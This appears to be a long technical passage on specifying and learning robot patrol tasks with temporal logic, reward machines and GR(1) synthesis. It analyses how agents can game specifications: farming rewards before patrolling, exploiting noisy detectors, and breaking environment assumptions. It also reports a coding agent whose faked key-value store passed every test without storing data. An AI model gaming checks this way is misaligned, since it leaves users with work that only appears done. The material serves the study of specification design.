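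3. The probability that no door opens in N pushes is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the probability of failure in that building is at least half of this.
4. To keep the failure probability below δ, the learner needs N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p). As p approaches 0, this number grows without limit.

If p is one in ten million, a million pushes have only about a 10 percent chance of opening either door. The learner needs at least 16 million pushes to bring δ down to 10 percent. A designer willing to wait could run that many, but can't tell whether 16 million is enough without knowing p. The result holds even if the learner has a simulator and can sample any action in any state any number of times.

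To extend the proof to every formula that a fixed number of steps can't settle, Yang and colleagues show that each such formula has a repeating sequence whose verdict a different continuation could still reverse, however long the sequence has repeated. For GF A, one such sequence is A forever, since the robot could still leave the room and never return. The lobby produces the labels of that sequence while the doors stay shut. The sequence continues behind one door and changes behind the other so that the verdict is reversed.

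Discounted reward avoids this problem because it gives little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for reaching the corridor, the best policy in the lobby is worth about 0.00001 when p is one in ten million. Pushing the wrong door forever is worth 0, which is within any reasonable tolerance of the best, so the PAC guarantee for discounted reward holds here even for a robot that never starts its patrol.

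Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar impossibility result for safety properties. They attribute it to how a tiny change in the transition probabilities can completely change which policies are good. If the door of room D never jams, the endless patrol has satisfaction probability 1, but if each visit has a one in ten million chance of jamming the door permanently, that probability is 0. A robot that has made a million visits without a jam can't distinguish between these two cases.

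The theorem is about guarantees that hold in every environment, so training can still succeed in particular ones. The learners of Hahn and colleagues and of Kazemi and colleagues found optimal policies in their test problems. But when Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on an environment like the lobby, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed for a 90 percent chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as p fell. A designer who sees a learner settle on a policy can't tell from that alone whether it has finished learning or has yet to encounter a rare event that matters.

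### Assuming more or asking for less

One reply is to give the learner some information about the environment. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) argue that the numbers of states and actions don't fully capture how hard an environment is to learn, so they add the *ε-recurrence time*, T. For a fixed policy, T is the smallest number of steps after which the run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, settled in an end component and visited every state in it at least twice. For a whole environment, T is the largest such time over all policies that depend only on the current product state. After T steps, the run so far usually shows which states it will keep returning to. In the lobby, T grows roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a bound on T gives the learner the information it was missing.

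Their algorithm, ω-PAC, builds a model of the product from experience. It treats any action tried fewer than k times in a state as certain to lead to success, which makes the agent try it. It then computes the best policy in this optimistic model, follows it for T steps, updates the counts and repeats. It stops once the policy can no longer reach an action tried fewer than k times within T steps. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best possible. The number of samples grows at most polynomially, roughly with the cube of T.

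Perez and colleagues tested it on a task much like a small patrol, a grid where the robot must visit two cells infinitely often and avoid a trap. The product has 12 states and four actions, and T is 19. With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total. The program took about 40 minutes. The guarantee is only that the satisfaction probability is within 0.3 of the best, although every policy they observed was optimal. Their other experiment suggests that far fewer samples would be enough in practice.

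The designer still has to know T, and Perez and colleagues give an upper bound for designers who know only the smallest nonzero transition probability. For 12 states and a smallest probability of 0.2, the bound is about 20 billion steps, while the true T in their grid was 19. Using such a loose bound preserves the theoretical guarantee but makes training impractically long.

Yang and colleagues list several other responses, which weaken the objective instead. A designer can specify a task whose outcome is decided within a fixed number of steps, such as "complete 50 laps in the first 1,000 steps". Such a task is learnable with guarantees but doesn't require the learner to keep patrolling afterwards. An algorithm can also output a guaranteed bound on how far its policy is from optimal, although in the worst case the bound only shows that the policy could be as bad as possible.

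Another option is to discount the logic itself, so that events count for less the later they happen. Michael Littman and colleagues proposed such a logic in 2017, and Alur and others studied another in 2023. Perez and colleagues caution that these formulas differ significantly in meaning from ordinary LTL formulas.

Discounting can give the same score to a patrol that satisfies GF A and one that violates it. In one common definition, F A is worth 0.99ᵏ if the next visit to A is k steps away. G takes the lowest value over all moments, after multiplying the shortfall from 1 at each moment by 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of steps until that moment. A robot that does clockwise laps forever then scores about 0.83 on GF A, with its lowest value just after the first visit, when the next one is 19 steps away. A robot that makes ten visits to A and never returns gets the same score, because by the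 time it stops, the discount has made the shortfall from never returning smaller than the shortfall from that first wait.

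## Can an agent farm rewards and still satisfy "infinitely often"?

The patrol machine gives the robot a reason to finish laps quickly but doesn't require it to keep going. The Büchi condition does require endless laps, but fast and slow laps satisfy it equally well. *Omega-Regular Reward Machines* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. An *omega-regular reward machine* is a reward machine with a set F of accepting transitions, like those of a Büchi automaton.

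The agent first maximises its satisfaction probability, then maximises expected discounted reward among the policies that achieve that maximum. No gain in reward can make up for even the smallest loss of satisfaction probability. For the patrol, the designer keeps the four-state ring and its reward, and also marks the transition from state 4 to state 1 as accepting.

### The dangling wire

Hahn and colleagues give the example of a robot that patrols the four corner rooms of an office, A, B, C and D. An electrical wire hangs across the path between A and B. The robot can avoid the wire by going from A to B via D and C and then retracing its steps. It can also try to fix the wire, which permanently disables the robot with probability 1/5 and otherwise permanently opens the short route.

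Suppose the wire hangs between A and B on our 20-tile ring. A safe round takes 30 steps, 15 to reach B the long way and 15 to come back through C and D. After a successful repair, a round takes 20. As with the service passage, the risky option has the higher expected value under the plain patrol machine. With γ = 0.99 and a start in room A, the safe route is worth about 3.0 points and the repair about 3.8, after allowing for the one-in-five chance of losing the robot. The robot would still choose the repair if repairs failed one time in three.

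With the accepting transition added, the probability of satisfying the specification is 1 on the safe route and 0.8 with the repair, so the robot takes the safe route whatever the rewards are.

To train an agent on this objective, Hahn and colleagues split each run into two phases:

1. In phase one, the agent earns the machine's ordinary rewards, with discounting replaced by an equivalent 1 − γ chance that the phase ends after each step. With γ = 0.99 it lasts 100 steps on average.
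2. In phase two, the ordinary rewards stop and the ζ construction takes over, with a prize of f instead of 1 for ending the run. Phase two is therefore worth about f times the satisfaction probability.

The designer must choose f large enough that a loss of probability outweighs any gain in reward. On our ring, the repair gains about 0.8 points in phase one and loses 0.2f in phase two, so f must be above about 4.

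In the office experiment, f was 10 and ζ was 0.5. The product had 876 states, and Q-learning ran for 350,000 episodes in 165 seconds. The learned policy patrols without touching the wire, and its values matched those from an exact calculation. Such a low ζ was safe because some policy satisfies the specification with probability 1.

The strict order can also be too cautious. Even if the repair failed only one time in a billion, the robot would have to take the long way forever and complete a third fewer laps. Most building managers would probably accept that risk, but this objective can't express how much risk a faster patrol is worth.

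### Farming first and patrolling later

In the wire example, the reward and the condition both favour laps. A short lemma in the same paper shows that the condition gives much less protection when the reward can be farmed. Hahn and colleagues use the lemma to prove that an optimal policy may not exist.

At each step, the agent writes the letter a or b. Each a earns a reward of 1 and each b earns 0. The condition is that b occurs infinitely often. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, writing a forever earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100, but violates the condition. Writing a for n steps and then b forever satisfies the condition with certainty and earns 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ), which is just over 99 for n = 459.

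Every satisfying run contains a b at some finite step, so no satisfying policy can earn the full 100. The agent can always earn more by farming for longer before the first b, so there is no best satisfying policy.

The same happens on the ring if the reward is one point per room entry and the condition is the patrol. Shuffling at A's door forever earns about 50 points. A robot that shuffles for 458 steps and then patrols forever earns only about 0.3 of a point less, and it satisfies the condition with probability 1.

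The training method follows the same order. To get a policy for the real environment, Hahn and colleagues suggest following the phase-one policy until the remaining discounted reward is negligible, then switching to the phase-two policy. If the best phase-one behaviour is a farming loop, the robot farms rewards until the switch and patrols only afterwards.

The switch has to come from a clock or a random draw. An agent that made a new plan at every step would postpone b forever, because it would face the same future at step 460 as at step 1 and discount it in the same way. The paper compares these machines to a *Ulysses contract*, named after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens safely. Under this contract, Ulysses can listen for as long as he likes, provided he eventually sails on.

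Hahn and colleagues propose the same kind of machine for CoastRunners, the game in which the boat circled a lagoon for points. The points would count only if the boat eventually finishes the race. But at γ = 0.99, a boat that circles for 459 steps and then finishes collects about 99 percent of what circling forever is worth. A more patient agent would circle for longer, since at γ = 0.9999 it takes about 46,000 steps to collect the same share. The boat does finish, which is an improvement, but players want to finish *quickly*, and "eventually" doesn't require that.

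The condition rules out farming forever. A policy that never leaves A's door has satisfaction probability 0, so if the robot can patrol with probability 1, that policy ranks below one that patrols, no matter how much reward it earns by staying there.

The condition also rules out farming that endangers the task. Suppose each circle in the lagoon carries a one-in-a-million risk of wrecking the boat, while going straight to the finish carries none. Every circle lowers the chance of finishing, so the strict order forbids even the first. Without that risk, the boat can circle any number of times before finishing. How much farming the condition allows therefore depends on whether farming is perfectly safe, which may have little to do with how much the designer would tolerate.

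### Visits that become ever rarer

Discounting makes it worthwhile to farm first, so one response is to replace discounting. Kazemi and colleagues define a version in which the agent maximises its average reward per step among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. A finite stretch at the start doesn't affect a long-run average, so the agent gains nothing from 459 steps of farming.

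However, the agent can still gain reward by farming between visits. Suppose it writes b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and writes a at every other step. In the first 1,048,576 steps it writes b only 21 times. The rate of b falls to zero, so the long-run average reward is 1, the same as if the agent never wrote b. Yet b occurs infinitely often, so the run satisfies the condition. The agent therefore gets the full farming reward under averaging, whereas it could only get close to it under discounting.

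A robot that visits room A at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on satisfies GF A. As Almagor, Hirshfeld and Kupferman point out in *Promptness in ω-regular automata* (2010), acceptance puts no bound on the number of transitions between successive visits. A robot could satisfy the whole patrol formula by shuffling at A's door for 20 steps, doing a lap, shuffling for 40 steps, doing another lap, and so on.

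One could reasonably reply that no real robot would behave like this, because it would have to count to larger and larger numbers. A policy with finite memory in a finite environment produces a finite *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends only on the current one. With probability 1, a run of such a chain settles in an end component and visits every state there at a positive long-run rate. So if accepting transitions keep recurring, they do so at a positive rate.

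On the ring, the reply is especially strong for policies that always choose the same action for the same pair of tile and machine state. Once the robot returns to a pair it has already visited, it repeats the same loop forever, so a robot that shuffles once at A's door never leaves. A policy of this kind that satisfies the patrol formula therefore never shuffles, and because only 76 pairs are reachable, it takes at most 76 steps between accepting transitions.

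The reply is much weaker if the policy can choose at random. Suppose that each time the robot is in A with the machine waiting for B, it starts a lap with probability one in a million and otherwise steps out and back in. This policy also uses only the tile and the machine state, and it satisfies the patrol formula with probability 1. It starts a lap about once every two million steps, which is a positive rate but too low to be useful to the building's owner. In the two-letter example, an agent that writes b with probability one in a million at each step earns 99.9999 of the possible 100.

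### Limiting the wait

Researchers have proposed several stricter requirements. The table applies them to three robots that satisfy the patrol formula. One farms rewards for 459 steps and then patrols without a break, one does a single lap every million steps, and one keeps doubling the time between laps. The deadline in the table is around 40 steps.

| Requirement | Designer's choice | Farm 459 steps, then patrol | One lap per million steps | Doubling gaps |
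|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitely often | none | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Gaps have some bound | none | allowed | allowed | excluded |
| Deadline, from some point on | a number | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Deadline, from the start | a number | excluded | excluded | excluded |
| Smallest longest gap in the long run | a proposition | allowed | excluded | excluded |
| Lowest average cost per cycle | a proposition and costs | allowed | excluded | excluded |

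The formula F≤k A sets a deadline by requiring A now or within the next k steps. It abbreviates nested uses of X, so ordinary LTL can already express it. On the ring, a designer can require GF≤19 for each of the four rooms. A robot walking steadily clockwise waits at most 19 steps for any room, so it just meets the requirement and has no time to do anything else.

A looser deadline leaves time for farming. With k = 39, the robot has 20 spare steps per lap, enough to re-enter room A ten times. At one point per room entry, it then earns 14 points in 40 steps, or 0.35 per step instead of 0.2. If a designer allows the extra steps for delays, such as people in the corridor, the robot can use them to farm when there are no delays.

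*From Liveness to Promptness*, by Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, notes that the designer needs to know k in advance, although it may depend on a system that nobody has built yet. It also notes that a large k can make the automaton very large. On the ring, a simple design with a separate 20-value timer for each room has 160,000 combinations of timer values.

Designers use deadlines in robotics. *Optimal Mission Planner with Timed Temporal Logic Constraints* (2015) describes a planner that takes a time bound for each region under surveillance, written in a temporal logic with explicit times, and searches for the optimal way to control the robot within those bounds.

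*Infinite-state games with finitary conditions* (2013) defines one version of the deadline that applies from the first step and another that applies only in the limit. Under the limit version, no finite beginning of the run counts, so a robot can still farm rewards for 459 steps before it starts to meet the deadline.

Kupferman and colleagues add a *prompt eventually* operator to LTL, so the designer doesn't have to choose or know the deadline k. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if there is some fixed k that works as the deadline in all of its runs. This rules out gaps that keep doubling, since they eventually exceed any fixed k.

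One way to find a controller that meets such a formula is to give it an extra output, a colour that is always red or green. The controller must change the colour infinitely often and meet each prompt requirement within two stretches of constant colour. Ordinary LTL can express both conditions. If any controller can meet them, then one with a finite number of states, n, can too. That controller can't keep the same colour for more than n + 1 steps. If it did, it would pass through some state twice, and inputs that repeated this loop would keep the colour the same forever. It therefore meets each prompt requirement within 2n + 2 steps.

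The method is no harder than ordinary LTL in the worst case. But the bound k comes from the size of the controller, not from what the task requires. A robot that does one lap per million steps still satisfies the prompt version of the patrol, with k around a million.

In *Finitary Winning in ω-Regular Games*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn (2009) study a similar requirement for automata. They model the environment as an opponent and require some fixed but unknown bound on the waits. Their motivating example is a lift controller, which would be useless if its response time kept growing from one request to the next.

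They also describe a controller that receives two types of request. If it always serves the most recent type first, it eventually serves both, but an older request can wait longer and longer while newer ones overtake it. If it serves requests in order of arrival, every request waits at most six transitions. Both strategies satisfy the ordinary condition, but only the second satisfies the *finitary* one.

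Chatterjee and colleagues note that in a game with a plain Büchi condition, a controller that can force infinitely many visits against every opponent can also force them with bounded gaps. The designer of an unordered patrol in such a game can therefore require bounded gaps without making the patrol impossible.

Randomness can make the finitary condition impossible to satisfy. Suppose the robot has to push open the door each time it enters room A, and each push fails with probability 1/2. Even if the robot keeps pushing, the waits will exceed every fixed bound with probability 1, because the door will eventually stick ten times in a row, and later a hundred. Every policy therefore fails the finitary condition, even though a robot that keeps pushing satisfies GF A with probability 1. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) describes a similar limit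 for programs that run side by side, where promptness generally can't be guaranteed if the scheduler can delay a program without bound.

*Optimal Path Planning under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Smith, Tůmová and colleagues, 2010) presents an algorithm that minimises the wait between repetitions instead of setting a bound on it. The designer picks an *optimizing proposition* π, such as "the robot is at a site where it can upload data", and adds GF π to the formula. Among all runs that satisfy the formula, the algorithm finds one whose longest gap between occurrences of π is as small as possible in the long run.

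They prove that at least one optimal run consists of a finite beginning followed by a single cycle repeated forever. The algorithm can therefore search the product for the best cycle through an accepting state. They tested it on a robot that gathers data in a road network. The journal version is *Optimal path planning for surveillance with temporal logic constraints* (2011).

The designer doesn't need a number, but does need to choose π carefully. Suppose π is "the robot is in room A" on our ring. The smallest possible longest gap is 20 steps, because the robot has to get to C, ten steps away, and back. But between laps it can stay in room A for a million steps without lengthening that gap. The designer can instead make the four-state counter part of the environment and have π mark the moment the counter closes. Then every lap eventually has to take 20 steps, which leaves no time for farming.

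When the environment involves chance, an average is more useful than a maximum. *MDP Optimal Control under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2011) minimises the *average cost per cycle*, where a cycle runs from one occurrence of π to the next. Its algorithm finds an optimal policy only under what the paper calls heavy restrictions. *Optimal Control of MDPs with Temporal Logic Constraints* (2013) uses the same kind of measure for surveillance and still guarantees that the robot satisfies the formula. If each step costs 1, a door that very rarely sticks for a hundred pushes hardly affects the average, but the average becomes infinite if the gaps between occurrences of π keep doubling.

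These planning methods avoid farming partly because their only objective is to minimize the wait, so there are no other rewards to collect on the way. A designer who adds another reward, such as a bonus for checking windows, has to decide how much extra waiting to accept for it.

### A weight between the patrol and the bonus

Shah and colleagues study exactly this combination, an LTL formula that the agent should satisfy and a separate reward that it should collect along the way. In principle they want the same strict order as an omega-regular reward machine. In practice they train the agent on a weighted sum,

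R + λV,

where R is the expected discounted total of the separate reward, V is the value of the rewards for satisfying the formula, and λ is a weight.

They prove that a large enough λ enforces the strict order, assuming that every policy with less than the best possible V falls short by more than some fixed amount ε. λ must then exceed (R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)), where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest single-step rewards. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, λ must exceed 1,000. Because ε is usually unknown, they tune λ by experiment.

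On the map with three regions to patrol and purple bonus regions, the agents that earned the patrol reward only for completed rounds never completed one. Plots of their paths show that they instead quickly found places where purple regions lie close together and visited those regions repeatedly. One agent settled in a corner, where the random part of its movements would push it around least.

CyclER, which rewards each step of progress once per round, produced different paths. Its agents circled the map and detoured to purple regions, some quite far from the route. To see whether the bonus had changed their behaviour, Shah and colleagues also trained agents with CyclER and no bonus. These averaged 2.2 rounds and happened to collect a bonus of 27. Agents trained with both CyclER and the bonus averaged a much larger bonus, 45, and slightly fewer rounds, 2.0.

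The results for different weights show how much depends on λ, even with CyclER.

| λ | Rounds completed | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0 | 62.7 |
| 200 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| 300 | 2.0 | 37.2 |
| 400 | 2.1 | 34.3 |

The behaviour switches abruptly from farming to patrolling between λ = 200 and λ = 300. At 200 the agent completes no rounds, and at 300 it completes about as many as at 400. A designer who stopped at 200 would have a correct formula and a sensible bonus, but the robot would only farm. The problem is easy to fix once somebody has counted the completed rounds, but checking the formula and the bonus wouldn't reveal it.

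The limited length of training runs probably helps explain why the successful agents didn't farm first and patrol later. Their patrol reward shrinks with each completed round but not with the time between rounds, so in an endless run, waiting wouldn't reduce it. In a run that ends, an agent gets no reward for progress it hasn't made by then, so the run's length acts as a deadline. The office experiment with the dangling wire had a similar deadline. During phase two, training started a new episode whenever the robot went more than 100 steps without an accepting transition.

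## How can a patrol specification itself be wrong?

If a patrol specification is wrong, a robot can satisfy it with probability 1 and still leave the building unguarded. For this reason, a common objection to temporal logic and reward machines is that they only change where the designer's intent is written down. A designer who makes mistakes in a reward can also make them in propositions, formulas and assumptions about the building, and an agent can exploit those mistakes too.

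Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI agents that write software, in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*. They describe a *requirement gap* between what people want and the requirements they write down, and a *model gap* between the real world and the description of it that a check relies on. A machine-checked proof that a program meets its written requirements closes neither gap. In one of their examples, an agent had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that returns the value saved under a given key. The agent's version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. It regenerated them on request, which worked because the test values were predictable. Nobody had written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in it, and the test data was unlike real data.

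A patrol specification may rely on unreliable detectors, contain rules that hold only because nothing triggers them, make assumptions that the robot can break, or leave out something important.

### Detectors that report the wrong room

Formulas and simple reward machines depend on the building only through the labels. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that the detectors that produce those labels work perfectly, but acknowledge that this is unrealistic for many real problems. They write that if a detector sometimes fails, it is unclear what the machine's next state should be.

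Even a good detector gives many false reports of a rare event. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) work through an example in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*. Two of the 108 tiles in a simulated office have coffee machines, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time, whether or not the robot is at one. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine is only 0.65, because the robot is usually somewhere else and every step there is a chance for a false alarm. On our ring, each room takes up one tile in 20, so the same calculation gives

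0.99 × 0.05 / (0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.84.

About one report in six is false.

The patrol machine advances on false reports as well as true ones. Suppose each room's sensor is wrong with probability e at every step, independently of the other sensors and of earlier steps. A robot parked in the corridor then completes the machine's cycle every 4/e steps on average. If e is 1 percent, this takes 400 steps, so patrolling still earns far more. If e is 20 percent, it takes only 20 steps, the length of a real lap. At that error rate, parking in room A earns even more than parking in the corridor, because A's sensor usually fires when the machine needs that signal to advance. A robot parked in A earns about 0.062 per step, while one that walks steadily clockwise with the same sensors earns about 0.058.

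The formulas are even more sensitive to errors, because an endless run gives a rare error infinitely many chances to occur. With any error rate above zero, all four room propositions are true infinitely often with probability 1, wherever the robot is, so every policy satisfies the unordered patrol formula with probability 1. Every policy satisfies the ordered formula with probability 0, because the sensors eventually report A and then C with no B in between. Under either formula, a parked robot therefore has the same satisfaction probability as a patrolling one.

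These problems arise when the reward comes from the faulty detector. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) study a milder case, in which rewards follow the true labels during training but the agent sees only a detector's guesses. They prove that the choice of detector then has no effect on which behaviour is optimal. It can still mislead the agent about the machine's current state, so they compared three ways of estimating that state:

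- The *naive* method treats the detector's best guess as fact.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for each machine state and treats every reading as new evidence.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* predicts the machine state from the whole history, for example with a neural network trained to do so.

In one task, a mining robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. Suppose the detector gives a cell a 0.3 chance of holding gold. Independent updating treats each dig as a separate chance, so the robot's belief that it has gold is 0.3 after one dig, 0.51 after two and 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k. But the cell either holds gold or doesn't, so digging there again should not change the belief. In the experiments, agents that used this method kept digging at the same cell. In a kitchen-cleaning task, they often stayed in the entrance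 hall while their belief that the chores were done kept rising.

The naive method also failed in a driving task, where agents often reversed through a red light. Their only camera faced forwards, so they couldn't see the light's colour when they reversed into the junction, and the naive method cannot represent that uncertainty.

The repeated digging resembles the shuffle at A's door, but it raises the robot's belief rather than its reward. A patrol robot could make the same mistake. If its detector gives a 0.3 chance that it is in room B when it is on a tile outside the door, ten readings there raise its belief that it has visited B to 0.97.

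Temporal dependency modelling did well in every task, almost matching an agent that had access to the true labels. But in every task except the simplest, it needed 2,000 training episodes labelled with the machine's true state. To collect such data for a patrol, a designer needs a reliable way of knowing where the robot was, at least during training.

Parac and colleagues don't use those labels. Their method, Prob-IRM, learns the reward machine itself from noisy readings and rewards the agent according to its belief that it has completed the task. Only the end of an episode and whether it ended in success are known for certain. The method treats each reading as if it were independent, so it can count the same evidence more than once. In the coffee example, three readings on one tile raise the belief from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this but report little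 effect in their experiments.

One task used to test Prob-IRM is a single lap of the patrol, visiting A, B, C and D in order. Only A's sensor was noisy. An earlier method that assumes its labels are correct solved the task with perfect sensors but failed when A's sensor was right 90 percent of the time. Prob-IRM succeeded at 90 percent and did somewhat worse at 80. In a separate test at 80 percent, it handled sequences of up to three locations well, started to decline at four and did drastically worse at five. The chance of recording a successful run without errors falls exponentially with the number of locations, so one lap of four locations is near the limit of what Prob-IRM can learn from such sensors.

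With noisy labels, a correct machine isn't always the best one. When Parac and colleagues made every sensor in the coffee task noisy, the learned machine outperformed a correct one written by hand. With the handwritten machine, small chances of false coffee and office reports could add up over an episode until the program treated the task as complete and stopped early. With the learned machine, the estimated probability of completion grew more slowly.

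### Rules that nothing triggers

A designer who wants the robot to respond to alarms might write "every alarm is followed by a visit" as G(alarm → F visit). A robot can satisfy this rule by unplugging the alarm so that it never sounds. The rule then holds *vacuously*, as the ordering rules do for a robot that never enters a room.

Maximising satisfaction probability can favour unplugging the alarm. Suppose that each alarm lowers a shutter over the room, and 1 percent of the time the shutter sticks permanently with the robot outside. If alarms keep sounding, a robot that answers every alarm it can has satisfaction probability 0, for the same reason as in the building with the jamming door. A robot that unplugs the alarm before it first sounds has satisfaction probability 1.

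The obvious repairs create new problems. Adding GF alarm requires alarms to keep sounding, so in a quiet building the robot would have to set them off. A reward machine that gives one point per answered alarm doesn't reward unplugging, but it does reward setting off alarms. The robot can trigger the alarm in room A, be counted as visiting the room on the next step, and repeat this for 0.5 points per step. The general rule that every rewarded loop must include a designated transition doesn't prevent this if the designer designated "alarm answered".

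A rule can also be empty because of other rules in the same specification. Suppose the designer adds that alarms sound only while a door is open, and that all doors stay shut. No alarm can sound in any run that satisfies the specification, so the alarm rule adds nothing. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) detect vacuity automatically in a restricted form of temporal logic called GR(1). They do this by checking *satisfiability*, meaning whether any label sequence makes a formula true. In a simple version, a program keeps the other rules, negates the alarm rule and searches for a sequence that satisfies them all. If none exists, the alarm rule is redundant. Their tool also finds a *vacuity core*, which helps to locate the cause. They found that vacuities are common in specifications from the literature.

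Redundancy isn't always a mistake, though. In the ordered patrol, each of the four GF terms follows from the ordering rules and any one of the other GF terms, so the simple check would flag all four. But deleting all four would let the robot stay out of every room.

### Assumptions the robot can break

No robot can patrol a room whose door never opens. To avoid blaming the robot for that, a designer can make the patrol conditional on the door of room D:

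GF open → (GF A ∧ GF B ∧ GF C ∧ GF D)

This is a small GR(1) specification, short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". As *Spectra* (2019), a paper on a specification language of that name, explains, a GR(1) specification has *assumptions* about the environment and *guarantees* about the system. Each side can state what holds at the start, at every step, and infinitely often. The general form is

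(θᵉ ∧ G ρᵉ ∧ GF J₁ᵉ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₘᵉ) → (θˢ ∧ G ρˢ ∧ GF J₁ˢ ∧ … ∧ GF Jₙˢ),

where e marks the environment and s the system. In our example, the only assumption is that the door opens infinitely often.

Engineers use GR(1) for *reactive synthesis*, in which a program constructs a controller from the specification instead of training one. The controller must meet the guarantees however the environment behaves, as long as the environment satisfies the assumptions. A specification is *realizable* if such a controller exists. Synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, while GR(1) reduces this to a single exponential.

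The conditional formula holds for some robots that don't patrol.

| What happens | Door opens infinitely often | Robot patrols forever | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot patrols, door keeps working | yes | yes | holds |
| Robot patrols until the door jams shut for good | no | no | holds |
| Robot leans on the door and keeps it shut | no | no | holds |
| Robot sits in room A, door keeps working | yes | no | fails |

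The second row is what the designer wanted. In the building where D's door jams on 1 percent of visits, every policy satisfies the plain patrol formula with probability 0. With the assumption added, a robot that patrols until the door jams satisfies the formula with probability 1, but so does a robot that leans on the door from the first day. If the designer breaks the tie with a small penalty for movement, the robot will lean on the door.

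A toy forklift in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) had a similar problem. An early version of its specification assumed that the station sensor's reading doesn't change while the forklift is stopped, and that a forklift moving forward will eventually leave the station. Both assumptions were reasonable, but the controller stopped the forklift for good if it was still on the station one step after starting forward. The sensor reading then couldn't change, so the environment could no longer satisfy the second assumption, and the controller no longer had to meet its guarantees.

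A specification is *well-separated* if the system can't force the environment to violate its assumptions. To check this, a program replaces the system's guarantees with an impossible one, such as GF false, and tests whether any controller can still win. A controller could win only by making an assumption fail. In our example, the robot can do this by leaning on the door to keep it shut forever from some point on, so the specification isn't well-separated.

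Maoz and Ringert (2016) implemented such checks in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, ran them on 79 specifications, and found that non-well-separation is a common problem. Their tool also computes a strategy the system can use to force a violation, and a minimal set of assumptions responsible for it.

The designer of the patrol could then choose an assumption that the robot can't influence. For example, the designer could assume that D's door is *unlocked* infinitely often, if the building controls the lock. Leaning on the unlocked door would then no longer excuse the robot from its patrol. Researchers who generate assumptions automatically have long looked for assumptions with this property. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) accepts an assumption only if the system can't trivially make it false.

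Other methods keep the specification and restrict the controller. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2018) requires the controller to always leave the environment some way to satisfy the assumptions made about it. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024) construct "kind" controllers that never prevent an assumption from holding. On the ring, both requirements rule out a controller that leans on the door forever.

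GR(1) tools limit the damage in another way. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which a controller that makes an "infinitely often" assumption fail must still obey its safety guarantees. A robot that leans on D's door could skip the patrol but would still have to obey a rule such as "never enter a room during an evacuation".

Conner and colleagues generate controllers for robots whose actions can fail, including a small quadcopter. They compared two ways of specifying that the robot should make progress despite failures. When they combined one of them with a memory for unfinished actions, some specifications were realizable, but the resulting controllers entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Only the other formulation, used without that memory, gave working controllers in all six comparisons. Their software now checks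 each finished controller for such cycles and does not produce an executable version if it finds one, whereas a failed well-separation check only produces a diagnosis.

### What the specification leaves out

Both patrol formulas concern only the rooms, so the robot may do anything else on the way. In the office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the full task is to patrol A, B, C and D "without breaking any decoration". The last condition is necessary because the robot could visit all four locations and still step on the decorations.

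Rewarding fast laps can make an omission in the specification worse. Suppose the robot should close each door behind it, which takes one extra step per room, but the specification omits this requirement. A lap with closed doors takes 24 steps and earns 0.042 per step, while a lap that leaves every door open takes 20 steps and earns 0.05. The patrol machine gives 20 percent more reward per step to a robot that leaves the doors open. The Büchi condition doesn't distinguish between the two behaviors, since both satisfy it.

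Once somebody notices an omission, the repair is usually short, such as adding G ¬broken for the decorations. But the repair adds a new proposition, which needs its own detector. Parac and colleagues trained simple detectors for the office and measured them with the F1 score, which reflects both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detectors for the four patrol locations averaged between 0.84 and 0.92, while the decoration detector averaged only 0.59.

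An absolute ban can also conflict with an endless task. If every lap carries at least a one-in-a-million risk of knocking over a vase, every policy has probability 0 of satisfying the specification.

Toro Icarte and colleagues, who invented reward machines, write that a designer may neglect to penalise some undesirable change in the environment, and that an agent may find unintended ways to maximise its reward. They concede that "reward machines in general do not address this problem", though the machines may make it easier to specify behaviour that extends over time. That seems right for the patrol, since the four states exclude the shuffle at A's door but don't help a designer remember to consider the doors.

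### What automatic checks can find

The objection that formal languages only move intent is therefore largely correct, but it overlooks how much easier it is to inspect a specification than a bare reward. Before any robot moves, a program can answer several useful questions about the patrol:

- *Can any robot satisfy it here?* In the building with rooms B and C swapped, a search of the product finds no accepting cycle for the ordered patrol.
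- *How do two versions differ?* The program can look for a label sequence that satisfies the unordered formula but not the ordered one. It might return anticlockwise laps, and the designer then has to decide whether direction matters.
- *What does it accept?* The designer can run the automaton or reward machine on examples of good and bad patrols and see which ones pass.
- *Does this policy satisfy it?* With a full description of the building, a model checker can compute the exact probability.

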